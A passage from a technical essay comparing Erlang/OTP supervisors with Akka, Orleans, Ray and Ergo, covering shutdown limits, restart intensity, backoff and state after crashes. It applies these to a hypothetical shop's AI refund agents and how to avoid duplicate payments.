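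The supervisor is blocked while it waits for a child to stop, so a long limit can delay other restarts. If the order reader crashed during those 40 seconds, the supervisor couldn't replace it until the refund agent had stopped. Even the default limits can delay recovery under `one_for_all`. After the refund agent crashes, the supervisor can take up to ten seconds to stop the other two agents, and only then can it start the first replacement.

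An Elixir developer's forum post, *GenServer terminate/2 not called despite trap_exit*, describes what happens when the limit is too short. The developer had one server process that held reservations in a remote system for many client processes. It monitored the clients and released each client's reservation when that client ended. During a normal shutdown of the whole system, all the clients ended within moments, and the server received a `DOWN` message for each. Every release required a call to the remote system, so the server was still working through these messages when its supervisor sent the `shutdown` signal.

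The server trapped exits, so the signal became a message at the back of the queue. After 5 seconds the supervisor killed the server. Its `terminate` function never ran, the remaining `DOWN` messages were lost, and the remote system still held reservations for clients that no longer existed. The developer fixed this by extending the time limit. Splitting the reservations among several servers would also have worked.

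The same could happen to an email agent with a long queue, or to any agent that reads no messages while it waits for a model. Cleanup code may not run at all. In a forum thread started by sheharyarn, Saša Jurić, who wrote a book on Elixir, points out that `terminate` does not run when somebody kills the process outright. If the virtual machine dies, no code inside it runs, so only a program outside it can react. Jurić suggests that developers consider whether the cleanup is essential, since a system that doesn't depend on it is simpler. A refund agent should therefore record each payment as it makes it, and not leave this to `terminate`.

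`infinity` is the right value for a child that is itself a supervisor, since it may have a large subtree to stop. With a time limit, the parent could kill the lower supervisor after it had unlinked a child but before it had stopped that child, and the child would keep running with no supervisor. For a worker, `infinity` is risky because a hung worker prevents the entire tree from shutting down.

### When a parent ends normally

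With bare links, subagents keep running if their parent exits with the reason `normal`. A supervisor prevents this by stopping its children before it exits, even if its own exit reason will be `normal`. It sends them an exit signal with the reason `shutdown`, which they do not ignore, and then `kill` if necessary.

OTP 29 added `supervisor:stop`, a function that ends a supervisor directly. Its default reason is `normal`, and it returns only after the supervisor and its children have terminated. If the shop's subagents were under a supervisor and the program called this function after the last product return of the day, no refund agent would be left running overnight.

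A supervisor that receives `kill` dies before it can stop its children. Its links then end the children that do not trap exits. A contributor to the forum thread *Trap exits to ensure linked process exits?* found that generic servers that do trap exits also terminate whenever their parent does.

### Significant children and automatic shutdown

One version of the problem remains because the shop's orchestrator is not the supervisor. When the orchestrator writes its closing summary and finishes, the supervisor does not stop the three subagents, so they keep running with nothing directing them.

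The shop can move the orchestrator into the same group, as a fourth child that starts last. But the orchestrator still can't end the group by calling `supervisor:stop`. The supervisor would wait for the orchestrator to end while the orchestrator waited for the supervisor's reply, and neither could continue until a time limit ran out.

Erlang programmers dealt with idle supervisors well before AI agents. *EEP 56* (Scott and Uhlig, 2021), a formal proposal to change Erlang, describes groups of processes that cooperate on one piece of work. After the processes finished the work and exited, their supervisor stayed idle until somebody stopped it. Programmers worked around this in several ways. Some gave a child its supervisor's identifier so that it could send the supervisor an exit signal, but the child could then no longer run without that supervisor, for example in a test. Others made the child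 permanent and allowed no restarts, so that its exit shut down the whole group. This also prevented restarts after genuine crashes and filled the logs with crash reports about successful work. Some programmers copied OTP's supervisor and modified it.

Scott and Uhlig proposed letting programmers mark a child as `significant`, and OTP has supported this since version 24. The supervisor's `auto_shutdown` setting determines what happens when significant children finish. With `any_significant`, the supervisor stops the other children and then itself as soon as one significant child finishes. With `all_significant`, it does this only after the last significant child finishes. With the default, `never`, it rejects significant children to prevent accidental shutdowns of the group.

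Whether a significant child counts as finished depends on its restart type. A transient child must end normally, because the supervisor restarts it after a crash. A temporary child may end for any reason. A permanent child cannot be significant, because it never finishes.

In the shop, the orchestrator would be transient and significant, and the supervisor would be set to `any_significant`. If the orchestrator crashes, the supervisor starts a new one. If the orchestrator finishes with the reason `normal`, the supervisor stops the email agent, the refund agent and the order reader, in that order, and then ends with the reason `shutdown`. If a truncated answer made the orchestrator finish too early, the customer may still be waiting for the refund, but no agent is spending money without direction.

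Making the orchestrator temporary would cause a problem that Scott and Uhlig describe. Suppose the supervisor uses `rest_for_one` and the refund agent crashes. The supervisor stops the email agent and the orchestrator, because both started after it. It then restarts the refund agent and the email agent, but not the orchestrator, because temporary children never restart. The supervisor doesn't shut down either, because automatic shutdown applies only when a significant child ends by itself. The three subagents are left running without an orchestrator, which automatic shutdown was supposed to prevent.

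A shop that handles many returns could give each return its own group of four agents, with a `simple_one_for_one` supervisor above all the groups. The group supervisors should not be permanent, or the upper supervisor would restart each group as soon as it finished. If they are transient, they stay down after an automatic shutdown. However, a supervisor that gives up after too many restarts also exits with the reason `shutdown`, so the upper supervisor would leave that group down too. It could not tell a completed return from an abandoned one by the exit reason alone.

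### Restarting too much or too little

A supervisor applies the same strategy to every crash, but the processes that need restarting may depend on how far the work has got. If the refund agent crashes before it confirms the refund, the email agent has received nothing yet and can keep waiting. If the refund agent crashes after sending its last message, neither agent needs to restart. `rest_for_one` restarts both agents in both cases.

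Neykova and Yoshida make this objection in general form in *Let It Recover* (2017). They argue that fixed strategies often restart too many processes or too few, and that their correctness depends on the programmer arranging the tree properly. Their example is a negotiation between two teams. In each team, the members pass a price quote from one to the next until it reaches the leader. Both leaders send their quotes to a trader, who accepts one and rejects the other.

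If the third member of a team crashes before passing on the quote, only the first three members have to repeat their work. If the trader crashes after receiving the first leader's quote, every agent has to restart, because that quote is lost and the leader won't send it again. With `one_for_one` at the top of the tree, only the trader would restart, and it would wait forever for the missing quote. If the trader crashes after answering both leaders, the negotiation is over and no agent has to restart, but `one_for_all` would repeat the whole negotiation.

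Neykova and Yoshida compute the affected processes from the communication protocol. The programmer first specifies which messages each process sends to which others, and in what order. A tool then builds a graph of which messages depend on which earlier ones. For every point where a process might fail, the tool works out which processes have to roll back and how far, and stores the results in a table.

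Two rules determine the answers. First, if A sends to B, B sends to C, and C fails after receiving B's message, recovery has to begin with A rather than B, because B's message may have depended on A's. Second, a crash empties the failed process's queue, and the tool can't know in advance whether a given message will be waiting there, so the table lists that message's sender as possibly affected. When the crash happens, a sender that has already sent its message goes back and sends it again, and one that hasn't carries on.

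While the program runs, each process has a companion that follows its progress through the protocol. After a crash, the failed process's companion checks the table and notifies the companions of the affected processes, which restart those processes at the right point. Neykova and Yoshida proved that after such a recovery, processes never wait for each other forever, no message is left unread, and no process receives a message other than the one it is waiting for.

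In the shop, the order reader sends an order to the refund agent, which later sends a confirmation to the email agent. If the refund agent crashes in between, the method returns the order reader and the refund agent to the start of this exchange and leaves the email agent alone. None of the fixed strategies does that when the agents start in the usual order.

The method has two requirements that AI agents may not meet. First, it needs the full protocol in advance. A shop with a fixed sequence of steps could write one, but an orchestrator that chooses subagents as it goes could not. Second, the processes must keep no state of their own, because the method recovers by resending messages. Resending is harmless for a price quote but not for a payment request.

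Neykova and Yoshida built the method as a new kind of Erlang supervisor and compared it with `one_for_all`, because the other strategies left their test programs in inconsistent states. Most tests involved 100 or more processes on one computer. Computing the table took less than a second for each protocol. The largest gain came from a test in which 100 processes passed a message down a line and back, and the second-to-last one crashed before returning it. Only two processes had to restart, and the program finished 52% faster than with `one_for_all`. Neykova and Yoshida chose that point of failure to show the greatest possible gain. When a crash meant that every process had to restart, the extra bookkeeping made the program up to 7% slower.

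They also tested a program that downloads and indexes web pages, with crashes at random points. Over 100 runs, their method was faster on average, especially when a run had several crashes. In another version of this test, which they call anecdotal, every process had its own chance of failing, so many crashed at the same time. Their method still completed the work, but the `one_for_all` supervisor did not because it soon reached its restart limit.

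## Restart limits and the passing of failure up the tree

The `one_for_all` supervisor in Neykova and Yoshida's last test shut down because it had exceeded its limit on restarting its children. Every OTP supervisor has such a limit. Without one, a refund agent that crashes whenever it reads a certain order could crash and restart all night. A supervisor that exceeds its limit stops its children and then itself, which leaves the supervisor above it to handle the failure.

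### The rule

The programmer sets two numbers, the restart intensity (MaxR) and the period (MaxT). If more than MaxR restarts occur within MaxT seconds, the supervisor terminates all its children and then itself, with the exit reason `shutdown`. Erlang/OTP allows 1 restart in 5 seconds by default, and Elixir's `Supervisor` behaviour allows 3 in the same period.

In Klarna's *brod_supervisor3.erl*, a modified copy of OTP's supervisor code, the supervisor keeps a list of restart times. When it is about to restart a child, it adds the current time, deletes entries older than the period, and counts the rest. If more than MaxR remain, it gives up instead of restarting the child. With Erlang's defaults, the supervisor restarts the refund agent after its first crash and gives up if a second crash follows within 5 seconds.

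The supervisor keeps one list of restarts for all its children. If the order reader and the email agent each crash once within 5 seconds, the supervisor shuts down, even though neither crashed twice. A `simple_one_for_one` supervisor with 40 refund agents would end all 40 after two unrelated crashes in that time. Harrow and Lane's conference talk, *Let It Crash (But Not Everything)*, recommends breaking up "God Supervisors" into smaller nested groups, which gives each group its own restart count.

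According to the manual's tuning advice, the intensity sets how many restarts the supervisor allows in a quick burst, and the intensity and period together set the crash rate it allows indefinitely.

| Restarts / seconds | Largest quick burst | Crash rate tolerated indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 (Erlang default) | 1 restart | One every 5 seconds |
| 3 / 5 (Elixir default) | 3 restarts | One every 1.7 seconds |
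| 10 / 1 | 10 restarts | Ten per second |
| 5 / 30 | 5 restarts | One every 6 seconds |
| 1 / 6 | 1 restart | One every 6 seconds |
| 5 / 3600 | 5 restarts | One every 12 minutes |

The manual warns that a limit of 10 restarts in 1 second can let crash reports fill the logs until somebody intervenes. It suggests, for example, 5 restarts in 30 seconds, which leaves time to notice the failures and fix them. A limit of 1 restart in 6 seconds allows the same long-run rate, but the supervisor gives up at the second crash in a burst. With a limit of 5 restarts in 3,600 seconds, the supervisor terminates if a burst of five restarts is followed by one more crash almost an hour later. The manual says that such a crash should usually count as a separate incident, and recommends a period of 5 or 10 minutes.

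### From one supervisor to the next

When a supervisor exceeds its restart limit and shuts down, the supervisor above handles it like any other child that has ended. If the lower supervisor is permanent, the upper one restarts it and counts the restart towards its own limit. If it is transient, the upper one leaves it down, as in the shop with one group per return, and the failure goes no further. A worker's failures can therefore reach the top only if every supervisor in between is permanent.

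Each step up the tree restarts a larger part of the program, which may include the part that caused the trouble. Suppose the shop uses the nested arrangement, in which a lower supervisor manages the refund agent and the email agent, and an upper supervisor manages the lower supervisor and the order reader. The order reader has a damaged price for the kettle in its memory, and the refund agent crashes as soon as it receives that price. All the supervisors have Erlang's default restart limit.

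The lower supervisor restarts its two agents once, then shuts down at the second crash. The upper supervisor starts a new lower supervisor, whose list of restarts is empty. The order reader is still running with the damaged price, so the refund agent crashes twice more. The upper supervisor then shuts down too, stopping the order reader. When the supervisor above restarts this part of the tree, the new order reader fetches the price again from the shop's records, and the refund agent can do its work.

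### How crashes multiply

The new lower supervisor began with an empty list, so the refund agent had its full allowance of restarts again. The same reset happens at every level, so the allowances multiply.

With a limit of R restarts, a worker crashes R + 1 times before its supervisor shuts down. The supervisor above restarts that supervisor R times, so the lower supervisor runs R + 1 times and the worker crashes (R + 1)² times. With d levels of supervisors that all have the limit R, the worker crashes (R + 1)^d times before the top one shuts down. For R = 3 and d = 3, that is 4³ = 64 crashes. If the email agent sends its email and then crashes on the reply from the mail service, the customer can receive 64 copies.

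The manual warns against using the same restart limit on every level. It estimates the total number of restarts as the product of the limits, so two levels of 10 give 100. The exact number of crashes until the top supervisor terminates is 11 × 11 = 121. The estimate is much further off for small limits. With Erlang's default limit of 1 on three levels, the product is 1, but the worker crashes 8 times.

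The formula holds only if every failure falls within the period of the supervisor that counts it. With Elixir's 5-second period at all three levels, that requires a worker that crashes about ten times a second. If the email agent takes half a second to send its email and crash, the lowest supervisor gives up after every fourth crash, which is every 2 seconds. The middle supervisor gives up only if four of these failures occur within 5 seconds. Four of them span 6 seconds, so it never gives up, and the customer receives two emails a second until somebody notices and stops it.

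Longer periods at higher levels prevent this. For a worker that crashes at a steady pace, each level's period should be about R + 1 times the one below it, so 5, 20 and 80 seconds in this example. The top supervisor then shuts down after 64 crashes. Lower restart limits at the upper levels reduce that number.

The same multiplication affects any software that retries at several layers. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a guide to keeping large services running, describes a database beneath three layers of software. If each layer retries 3 times, one click can cause 64 attempts on a database that is already overloaded. An agent's harness often adds another layer by using a client library that retries by itself. If that library and each of three supervisor levels above it make 4 attempts, one call can become 256 payment requests.

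A post on agents whose retries multiply (tianpan.co, 2026) proposes a hard cap of two or three retries per operation across the whole system. If the client library retries three times, neither the gateway between the agent and the provider nor the agent's own loop may retry. Plain OTP supervisors cannot enforce this cap because each one counts only its own restarts.

### An agent that takes ten minutes to fail

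A process in a telephone switch can crash within milliseconds of starting, so a restart limit with a period of 5 seconds catches repeated crashes. But an AI agent may read documents and call a model for ten minutes before it fails.

With Erlang's default limit, the supervisor restarts the agent at once. The next failure comes ten minutes later, when the first restart is no longer on the list. The count never rises above 1, so the supervisor keeps restarting the agent, about 144 times a day. If each run uses 2 euros' worth of model calls, the shop pays 288 euros a day for nothing. If each run also refunds the kettle before it fails, and nothing detects the repeats, the customer receives 5,760 euros a day.

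Elixir's limit of 3 wouldn't help, and a limit of zero would allow no restarts at all, so an owner who wants even one restart has to change the period. To stop an agent after R restarts when each run lasts t seconds before failing, the period must be longer than R × t. For three restarts of an agent that fails after ten minutes, that means more than 30 minutes. The manual gives 5 restarts in an hour as an example of a mistake, but that setting would work quite well here, because the supervisor would give up at the sixth failure, an hour after the agent first started.

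But a long period works badly for a supervisor with many children. Over an hour, six of the shop's 40 refund agents might crash for unrelated reasons, and the supervisor would end the other 34. The shop needs a count for each task, such as each order number. This count has to be stored outside both the supervisor and the agent, because each loses its state when it restarts.

Graphile Worker's *Exponential backoff* describes a job queue that already works this way. The queue gives each job its own maximum number of attempts, so a job that keeps failing uses up only its own attempts.

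Even a restart limit per task doesn't bound the cost, because one attempt may cost ten cents and the next 50 euros. A refund task should therefore also have a maximum spend, in money or in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Each new attempt should get only what the earlier ones left, because if every restart renewed the budget, the total would again depend on how often the agent failed.

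The shop should also keep the supervisor's shared limit. If the payment service rejects every request, all 40 agents fail for the same reason. Separate counts alone would produce 40 separate reports, while a burst of crashes under one supervisor suggests a common cause.

### Why an OTP supervisor restarts at once

An OTP supervisor restarts a child without delay. If the new child fails to start, the supervisor tries again immediately, until a start succeeds or the supervisor exceeds its restart limit. If a child needs a database that is down for a minute, its supervisor can exceed the limit in a fraction of a second.

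Programmers have complained about this for years. In the forum thread *Supervisors > workers max_restarts*, an Elixir developer described a process that died whenever the outside service it connected to was unavailable, which brought down the whole application. Martyanoff (2021), in *delayed child restart with incremental back-off*, described the same problem with network connections and asked what had happened to a patch Richard Carlsson had submitted nine years earlier to add delays. Martyanoff thought restarting immediately was almost never right, because restarting does not fix errors in code and outside errors need time to clear.

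The next month, Scott and Uhlig (2021) proposed a per-child setting called `restart_delay` in *Delayed restarts of supervisor children*. They suspected that people had written their own versions of the supervisor because this setting was missing. Klarna's copy, which is one of these versions, waits for the set time and tries again instead of giving up when a child with a delay exceeds the limit.

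Fred Hebert (2021), who has written widely on Erlang, opposed the proposal in *EEP proposal*, arguing that a fixed delay is too crude. Clients of a struggling service usually need exponential backoff, where the wait grows after each failure, with jitter, a random variation that stops many clients from retrying at once. They often also need a circuit breaker, which blocks all calls to a service for a while after too many have failed. Adding all of this to the supervisor would complicate a small, dependable program.

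José Valim, who created Elixir, agreed. He wrote in *EEP proposal* (2021) that he had tried plain delays on processes that crashed from overload, and they had not worked. Google's guide has an example of how such delays can fail. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. The clients retry the 100 rejected requests a second later, on top of the new ones, so the server now receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The excess keeps growing even though every client waits a second before retrying.

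Hebert's main objection was that the supervisor is the wrong place for the delay. He pointed out that the right wait depends on the worker and the service it calls, including what a given error means, whether the service can take more load, and how many other workers are calling it. The supervisor has none of this information. If the supervisor delays restarts, other processes also cannot determine whether a missing process is waiting to retry or has given up.

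Hebert (2015) wrote in *Why have a supervisor behaviour?* that a restart should bring the system back to a known, stable state. If a programmer expects a connection to fail now and then, the start function should not depend on it. In the shop, the refund agent would start without a connection and then try to reach the payment service, waiting longer after each failure. It would stay alive throughout, so the orchestrator could ask it what was wrong and tell the customer that the refund would be late. Sleeping in the start function instead would block the supervisor.

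After a few days of this, Scott was inclined to drop the proposal. She still sympathized with the people who kept asking. They had a problem that a simple wait would solve, and the experts were telling them to write complicated retry code for reasons that didn't apply to them. Hebert conceded that they were poorly served, and suggested a ready-made behaviour for clients with backoff and circuit breakers built in. The current manual lists no delay among a child's settings. Some agent frameworks do include backoff policies in the supervisor, such as the one in Civitas' *Supervision*.

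### Giving up or waiting longer

Delays can also disable the restart limit, as Scott and Uhlig warned in their own proposal. Suppose a supervisor allows 3 restarts in 5 seconds and waits 2 seconds before each one. The first and fourth restarts are then at least 6 seconds apart, so the supervisor never exceeds the limit. An agent that takes longer to fail has the same effect.

Growing delays have another weakness with slow agents. In an example from delayed_otp's *DelayedSup*, an add-on supervisor for Elixir, the delay doubles after each failure but returns to its starting value if the last run lasted more than 5 seconds. A run of that length may be a sign of recovery for a web connection, but an agent that fails after ten minutes resets the delay every time, so the delay never grows.

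Graphile Worker bases the delay on the number of failed attempts, however long each one ran. The first delay is under 3 seconds, and each later delay is about 2.7 times the one before, up to a maximum of about 6 hours. On this schedule the ten-minute agent would start about 13 times in the first day, compared with 144 times under the default supervisor.

Waiting suits an outage. If the payment service is down for 20 minutes, the refund agent isn't at fault, and a person could do little except wait too. But if the order itself makes the agent fail on every attempt, longer waits only make the failures less frequent and harder to notice. After the first few hours, the customer would be waiting for attempts that came every 6 hours and could never succeed. Among agent systems, Wactorz uses growing delays, while Zhu's design has a limit of three.

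A refund agent can wait longer after each failed attempt while the payment service reports an outage, but only until a deadline, such as the date by which the shop promised the refund. Errors that waiting can't fix, such as a malformed request, should count against the task's limit or end the attempts at once. Google advises clients never to retry permanent errors. A timeout after a payment request needs more care, because the payment may have gone through.

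### At the top of the tree

When the top supervisor of an Erlang application exceeds its restart limit, it shuts down and the application ends. If the programmer marked the application as permanent, Erlang also stops all the other applications and then the node, which is a running instance of the Erlang runtime system. Something outside the node then has to start it again.

Erlang comes with a program called `heart` that restarts a failed node. Andersen (2015) describes it in *HEART* as a simple watchdog for machines where nothing else would restart the application, and prefers the operating system's service manager where there is one. According to Erlang/OTP's *heart(3)*, an operator can make `heart` wait a set number of seconds for the crash dump, a file that records the state of the failed node. After that, `heart` restarts the node even if the file is incomplete.

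That order of priorities makes sense for a telephone switch. Callers can redial after the node restarts. Collecting evidence before the restart would prolong the outage, and an engineer can read the crash dump later.

Restarting everything would be the wrong last resort for the shop's agents because it would begin the 40 open returns again, including those already refunded. A person should be at the top of this tree, and the affected tasks should stay stopped until that person decides what to do. *Your agent needs a supervisor not a retry loop* (tianpan.co, 2026) calls restart intensity a "human-escalation budget" because it sets how many failures the software handles before it interrupts somebody. The post criticizes ordinary retry limits because a task that exhausts them fails with no further recovery. In a supervision tree, the failure passes to a supervisor that can try a different model,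 divide the task differently or ask a person.

An OTP supervisor that exceeds its restart limit exits with the reason `shutdown`, whatever killed its children. The supervisor above it can only restart the same processes from the same list. The details of the crashes are in the log. An agent system needs additional code to choose a different model or plan, or to tell a person anything useful about the failure.

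A useful report on the kettle refund would contain the order number, the time and exit reason of each attempt, and the amount spent so far. Most importantly, it would list every request the agents sent to the payment service and any reply. If the shop's owner learned only that the refund agent had failed four times, they might issue the 40 euros by hand, and the customer could be paid twice.

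## Other actor frameworks and their defaults after a failure

An OTP supervisor restarts a failed child unless the programmer chooses otherwise. Later actor frameworks don't all share that default, and some have no supervisors.

Akka runs actors on the Java virtual machine. It has an older programming interface, Classic, and a newer one, Typed. Apache Pekko, an open-source fork of Akka, has the same two interfaces. Orleans is Microsoft's framework for .NET. Ray runs Python programs across a cluster of machines, and Ergo brings Erlang's processes and supervisors to Go.

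The table shows what happens if the programmer changes no settings. "Parent" means the supervisor in Erlang, and the actor or process that created the child in the other frameworks.

| Framework | When a child fails | When its parent ends | What survives a restart | Does the interrupted request run again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlang/OTP, with a supervisor | The supervisor restarts it | The supervisor stops it first | Only the start arguments | Only if it was in the start arguments |
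| Akka Classic | It restarts | It stops before the parent | Its address and waiting messages | No |
| Akka Typed | It stops | It stops before the parent | No restart by default; if added, as in Classic | No |
| Orleans | The caller gets an error, and the actor is available again at the next call | Actors have no parents | State saved to storage | Only if the caller repeats it |
| Ray actors | It stays down, and callers get an error | It dies too, unless it is detached | No restart by default; if added, what its constructor rebuilds | No |
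| Ergo | Its supervisor, if it has one, restarts it | It keeps running unless a link ends it | State stored outside the process | Only if the sender repeats it or it was in the start arguments |

### Restart, stop or wait for a call

After an exception, an Akka Classic actor restarts, whereas an Akka Typed actor stops unless the programmer has given it another strategy. The current documentation lists this as an important difference between the two interfaces.

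Akka (2017) announced the new default without giving a reason. Kuhn (2019), a former leader of the Akka team, later explained the redesign as a whole. Akka Classic suspends a failed actor and reports the failure to its parent, which sends back a decision on what to do. Messages pile up in the meantime, especially if the parent is busy. The parent also receives the details of each failure, so programmers may make its behaviour depend on them, and a child's failure can then spread upwards.

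In Typed, supervision is a wrapper around the actor that handles failures locally. By default, the parent is notified only when the actor has stopped permanently. Kuhn does not single out the changed default, but it may follow from this design, since an actor without a wrapper has nothing to restart it.

The wrapper can respond to each type of error differently, while an OTP supervisor only distinguishes normal exits from abnormal ones. The shop could restart its refund agent after a lost connection to the order records, but stop it after an unreadable reply from the payment service, because a payment may already have gone through.

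The wrapper can also delay a restart, a feature Hebert and Valim wanted to keep out of Erlang's supervisor. In Akka's example from 2017, the delay starts at 200 milliseconds and grows to at most 10 seconds, with up to 10% added at random. Akka dropped any message that arrived during the delay, so a refund order sent then would have been lost.

Orleans has no supervisors. Its actors are called grains, and a grain is more like a permanent address than a running process. The shop could have one refund grain for each order number. When another part of the program calls a grain, Orleans activates it by loading it into memory on one of the servers. If the grain's code throws an exception, the caller receives it. If the grain's server has crashed, Orleans activates the grain on another server at the next call. Microsoft says Orleans developers no longer have to decide where to create the supervision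 tree.

If a refund grain disappears halfway through a refund, nothing continues the refund until somebody calls the grain. Microsoft's *Cluster management in Orleans* puts the typical time to detect a failed server at about 15 seconds, and calls to that server's grains can time out until then.

Orleans keeps a directory of active grains to prevent two copies of one grain from running at the same time. However, Microsoft's *Orleans grain directory* describes the built-in directory as eventually consistent, so servers can disagree for a while. Two copies of a refund grain might therefore run briefly after a failure.

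Ray restarts a failed actor only if the programmer asks for it. According to Ray's *Actor fault tolerance*, `max_restarts` is 0 by default, and −1 allows any number of restarts. It limits the total number of restarts, regardless of how far apart they are. That suits the agent that takes ten minutes to fail, because a limit of 3 would stop it for good at its fourth failure. But an actor that crashed once a year would also use up its three restarts.

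When a person stops a Ray actor with `ray.kill`, it stays stopped unless they request a restart. An OTP supervisor restarts a permanent or transient child after a `kill`.

Ergo is the closest to OTP. Ergo Framework's *Supervision Tree* describes supervisors with the same role and similar restart strategies. They usually restart a worker only if it terminates abnormally, as OTP does with a transient child.

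### When the orchestrator ends first

With Erlang's bare links, the shop's subagents keep running if their orchestrator finishes with the reason `normal`. In Akka, an actor cannot outlive its parent, which is normally the actor that created it. Akka's *Part 1* shows this in a small test, where an actor that is told to stop does so only after its child has stopped. If the orchestrator had created the three subagents in Akka, all three would stop before it did, whether it finished or crashed.

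When an Akka actor has to stop, it first finishes the message it is processing. Apache Pekko's *Actor lifecycle* explains this behavior for the version of Akka that Pekko shares. An Erlang exit signal, by contrast, can end a process between any two steps. If an Akka refund agent sends the payment request and records the result while processing a single message, it will complete both before it stops. But if the payment service's reply arrives as a separate message, the agent will stop without reading it.

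Restarting an Akka parent also stops its children by default. Apache Pekko's *Fault Tolerance* explains that a restarted parent usually runs its set-up code again, so if the old children were still there, each restart would add another set. A programmer can keep the children, but must create them outside the code that the restart repeats. This may be worth doing for the shop, because a bug in the orchestrator would otherwise interrupt every refund in progress.

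By default, Ray ties each actor to its owner, the worker process that created it. If the owner dies, the actor dies too, and Ray does not restart it even if `max_restarts` allows restarts. A programmer can prevent this by making the actor detached, so that it has no owner. Ray's documentation includes a test in which one process creates an ordinary actor and a detached one, and the program then kills that process. Afterwards, a call to the ordinary actor fails, but a call to the detached one succeeds.

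A detached refund agent could finish a payment after its orchestrator had crashed. It could also keep spending money with nobody directing it, and Ray would restart it whenever it crashed until it reached its restart limit or somebody destroyed it. A developer who makes an agent detached therefore needs another way to stop it, such as a deadline or a maximum spend.

Orleans leaves recovery from a failure to the application, because grains have no parents. Microsoft's example is an online game with a manager grain, a game grain and several player grains. If the manager fails while starting a game, the application has to make sure the game does not start. If one player fails to join, the application can reset the other players' state and try again, or let the game go ahead and add that player later. This gives programmers the choice that Neykova and Yoshida found missing from OTP's fixed strategies,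 but they have to write the code for each case.

A grain is also hard to shut down permanently. If the shop's owner removed a refund grain from memory, the next call to it from any part of the program would activate it again. To stop its refunds, the owner would have to either withdraw the grain's access to the payment service or save a "stopped" mark in its stored state and have its code check for that mark.

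### One-way links in Ergo

If one Ergo process links to another, the first ends when the second does, but not the reverse. Ergo's documentation gives the example of a shared service with many workers, where the workers should end if the service does, but the service should survive the loss of a worker. The programmer creates two links if each process should end when the other does. The options `LinkChild` and `LinkParent` create links between a parent and a child while the child is starting.

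The shop has the same structure. In Erlang, its orchestrator has to trap exits to survive a subagent's crash, but then an exit signal from the shop's owner no longer ends it directly. In Ergo, the three subagents link to the orchestrator, which doesn't have to link back or trap exits, so an exit signal from the owner still ends it.

An Ergo process may not end as soon as it is sent an exit signal. Ergo puts exit signals in an urgent queue ahead of ordinary messages, but Go has no way to interrupt running code from outside. An orchestrator waiting two minutes for a model's answer will not react to the signal until the wait is over, unless its code can cancel the call.

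One-way links may also help when the orchestrator finishes normally. Ergo's documentation lists normal shutdown among the reasons an exit signal can carry and mentions no exception for it, so linked subagents that don't trap exits should stop when the orchestrator finishes, whereas Erlang processes would ignore the signal.

### What a restarted actor keeps

A restarted Erlang process has a new identifier and an empty message queue. When Akka restarts an actor, it clears the actor's own memory by replacing the object behind the existing address, but it keeps the messages that were waiting.

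Apache Pekko's *Supervision and Monitoring* gives the reason for clearing an actor's state after a failure. An actor can fail because of a bug triggered by one particular message, a temporary fault in something outside it, or damage to its own state. Unless the failure is recognisable, the state could be damaged, so it is safer to discard it. A programmer who is sure the state is sound can instead have the actor skip the failed message and continue with its state intact.

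If the orchestrator's correction about the kettle's lid was still in the refund agent's mailbox when the agent crashed, a restarted Akka agent would receive it, but an Erlang replacement would not. The Akka agent would no longer have a record of the refund being corrected, so its code would have to look up the order or ask the orchestrator.

Akka's restarts are also invisible to other actors. An actor can watch another, much as an Erlang process monitors another, but it is notified only when the watched actor stops for good. If the refund agent crashed and restarted four times in a morning, an orchestrator watching it would not be notified. An Erlang monitor would have reported the first crash, and the orchestrator could then have monitored each replacement. Hiding restarts keeps other code simple in a telephone switch or a web server, but when an agent makes payments, somebody should check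 what it did before it crashed.

Orleans can keep more, because a grain with saved state gets that state back from storage before its code runs, according to the Orleans documentation on the grain lifecycle. The saved state may be out of date or only partly changed if the failure came between two updates. Code that a grain should run when it leaves memory may also not run if its server crashes, so a refund grain should save each step as it happens.

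Ray restarts an actor by running its constructor again. Its documentation gives the example of an actor that counts its tasks, exits after every ten, and can be restarted up to four times. The count starts over after each restart, so the program prints the numbers 1 to 10 five times, and every later call fails. To keep the count, the programmer has to save it to a file and load it in the constructor. The file must be accessible from the whole cluster, because Ray may restart the actor on another machine.

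### The kettle refund under each default

Suppose the refund agent sends the payment request for 40 euros and crashes before it records the reply. The payment service pays, but the shop's records still show the kettle as awaiting a refund. This is true in every framework, but what happens next depends on the framework's defaults.

In Akka Classic, the agent restarts and takes the next message from its queue. Akka does not rerun the interrupted message, because a message that crashed an actor would probably crash it again and could trap it in a loop, according to a reply in the forum thread *Actor Mailbox after crashing/restarting*. The customer has been paid once, but the email agent is still waiting for a confirmation. If the orchestrator gives up waiting and resends the order, the customer is paid again and gets 80 euros in total.

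In Akka Typed, the agent stops without processing the other refunds in its queue. An orchestrator that watches the agent receives a signal with the cause of the failure, and can ask the payment service about the kettle refund before doing anything else. If the orchestrator watches the agent but doesn't handle this signal, it fails too, and the order reader and the email agent stop with it. An orchestrator that isn't watching the agent isn't notified of the failure.

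In Orleans, the caller determines what happens after a failure. The orchestrator gets an exception or a timeout, and Microsoft describes retrying as the most common response. It recommends retrying especially for actions that leave no half-finished changes behind, but a refund can leave such changes. A programmer who retried every failed call would send the customer a second 40 euros.

By default, Ray does not restart the failed agent, and the orchestrator gets an error. Ray's documentation warns that this error can appear even when the task succeeded, for example if the actor died just after finishing it, so the orchestrator must not treat the error as proof that no payment took place. Ray also does not retry the task by default, so it does not cause a second payment.

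Ray has a separate setting for repeating requests, `max_task_retries`, which is also 0 by default. If a programmer allows restarts but no retries, the restarted refund agent works and does not repeat the kettle refund. With five retries and enough restarts, Ray could run the refund six times and pay the customer 240 euros. Later refunds would also wait until the kettle refund succeeded, unless the actor handles several tasks at once. Ray's documentation recommends retries mainly for actors that only read data or hold nothing that needs rebuilding.

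The defaults are riskier for Ray's plain tasks, which are functions that run on the cluster without belonging to an actor. Ray's *Object Fault Tolerance* assumes that repeating a task does no harm, and allows three retries by default. Ray may even rerun a task that succeeded if it has lost the result and can't find another copy. A shop that wrote its refund as a plain task could pay it twice if the machine storing the first receipt broke down.

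In Ergo, a supervisor replaces the refund agent after it fails. If the order was among the start arguments, the customer may then get 80 euros, as in Erlang.

### Structured concurrency

Structured concurrency is a stricter rule for parents and children. A parent starts its children inside a block of code and cannot leave the block until all of them have ended. If one child fails, the block cancels the others, waits for them to end, and passes the error to the parent. Python's `TaskGroup` and Kotlin's coroutine scopes work this way.

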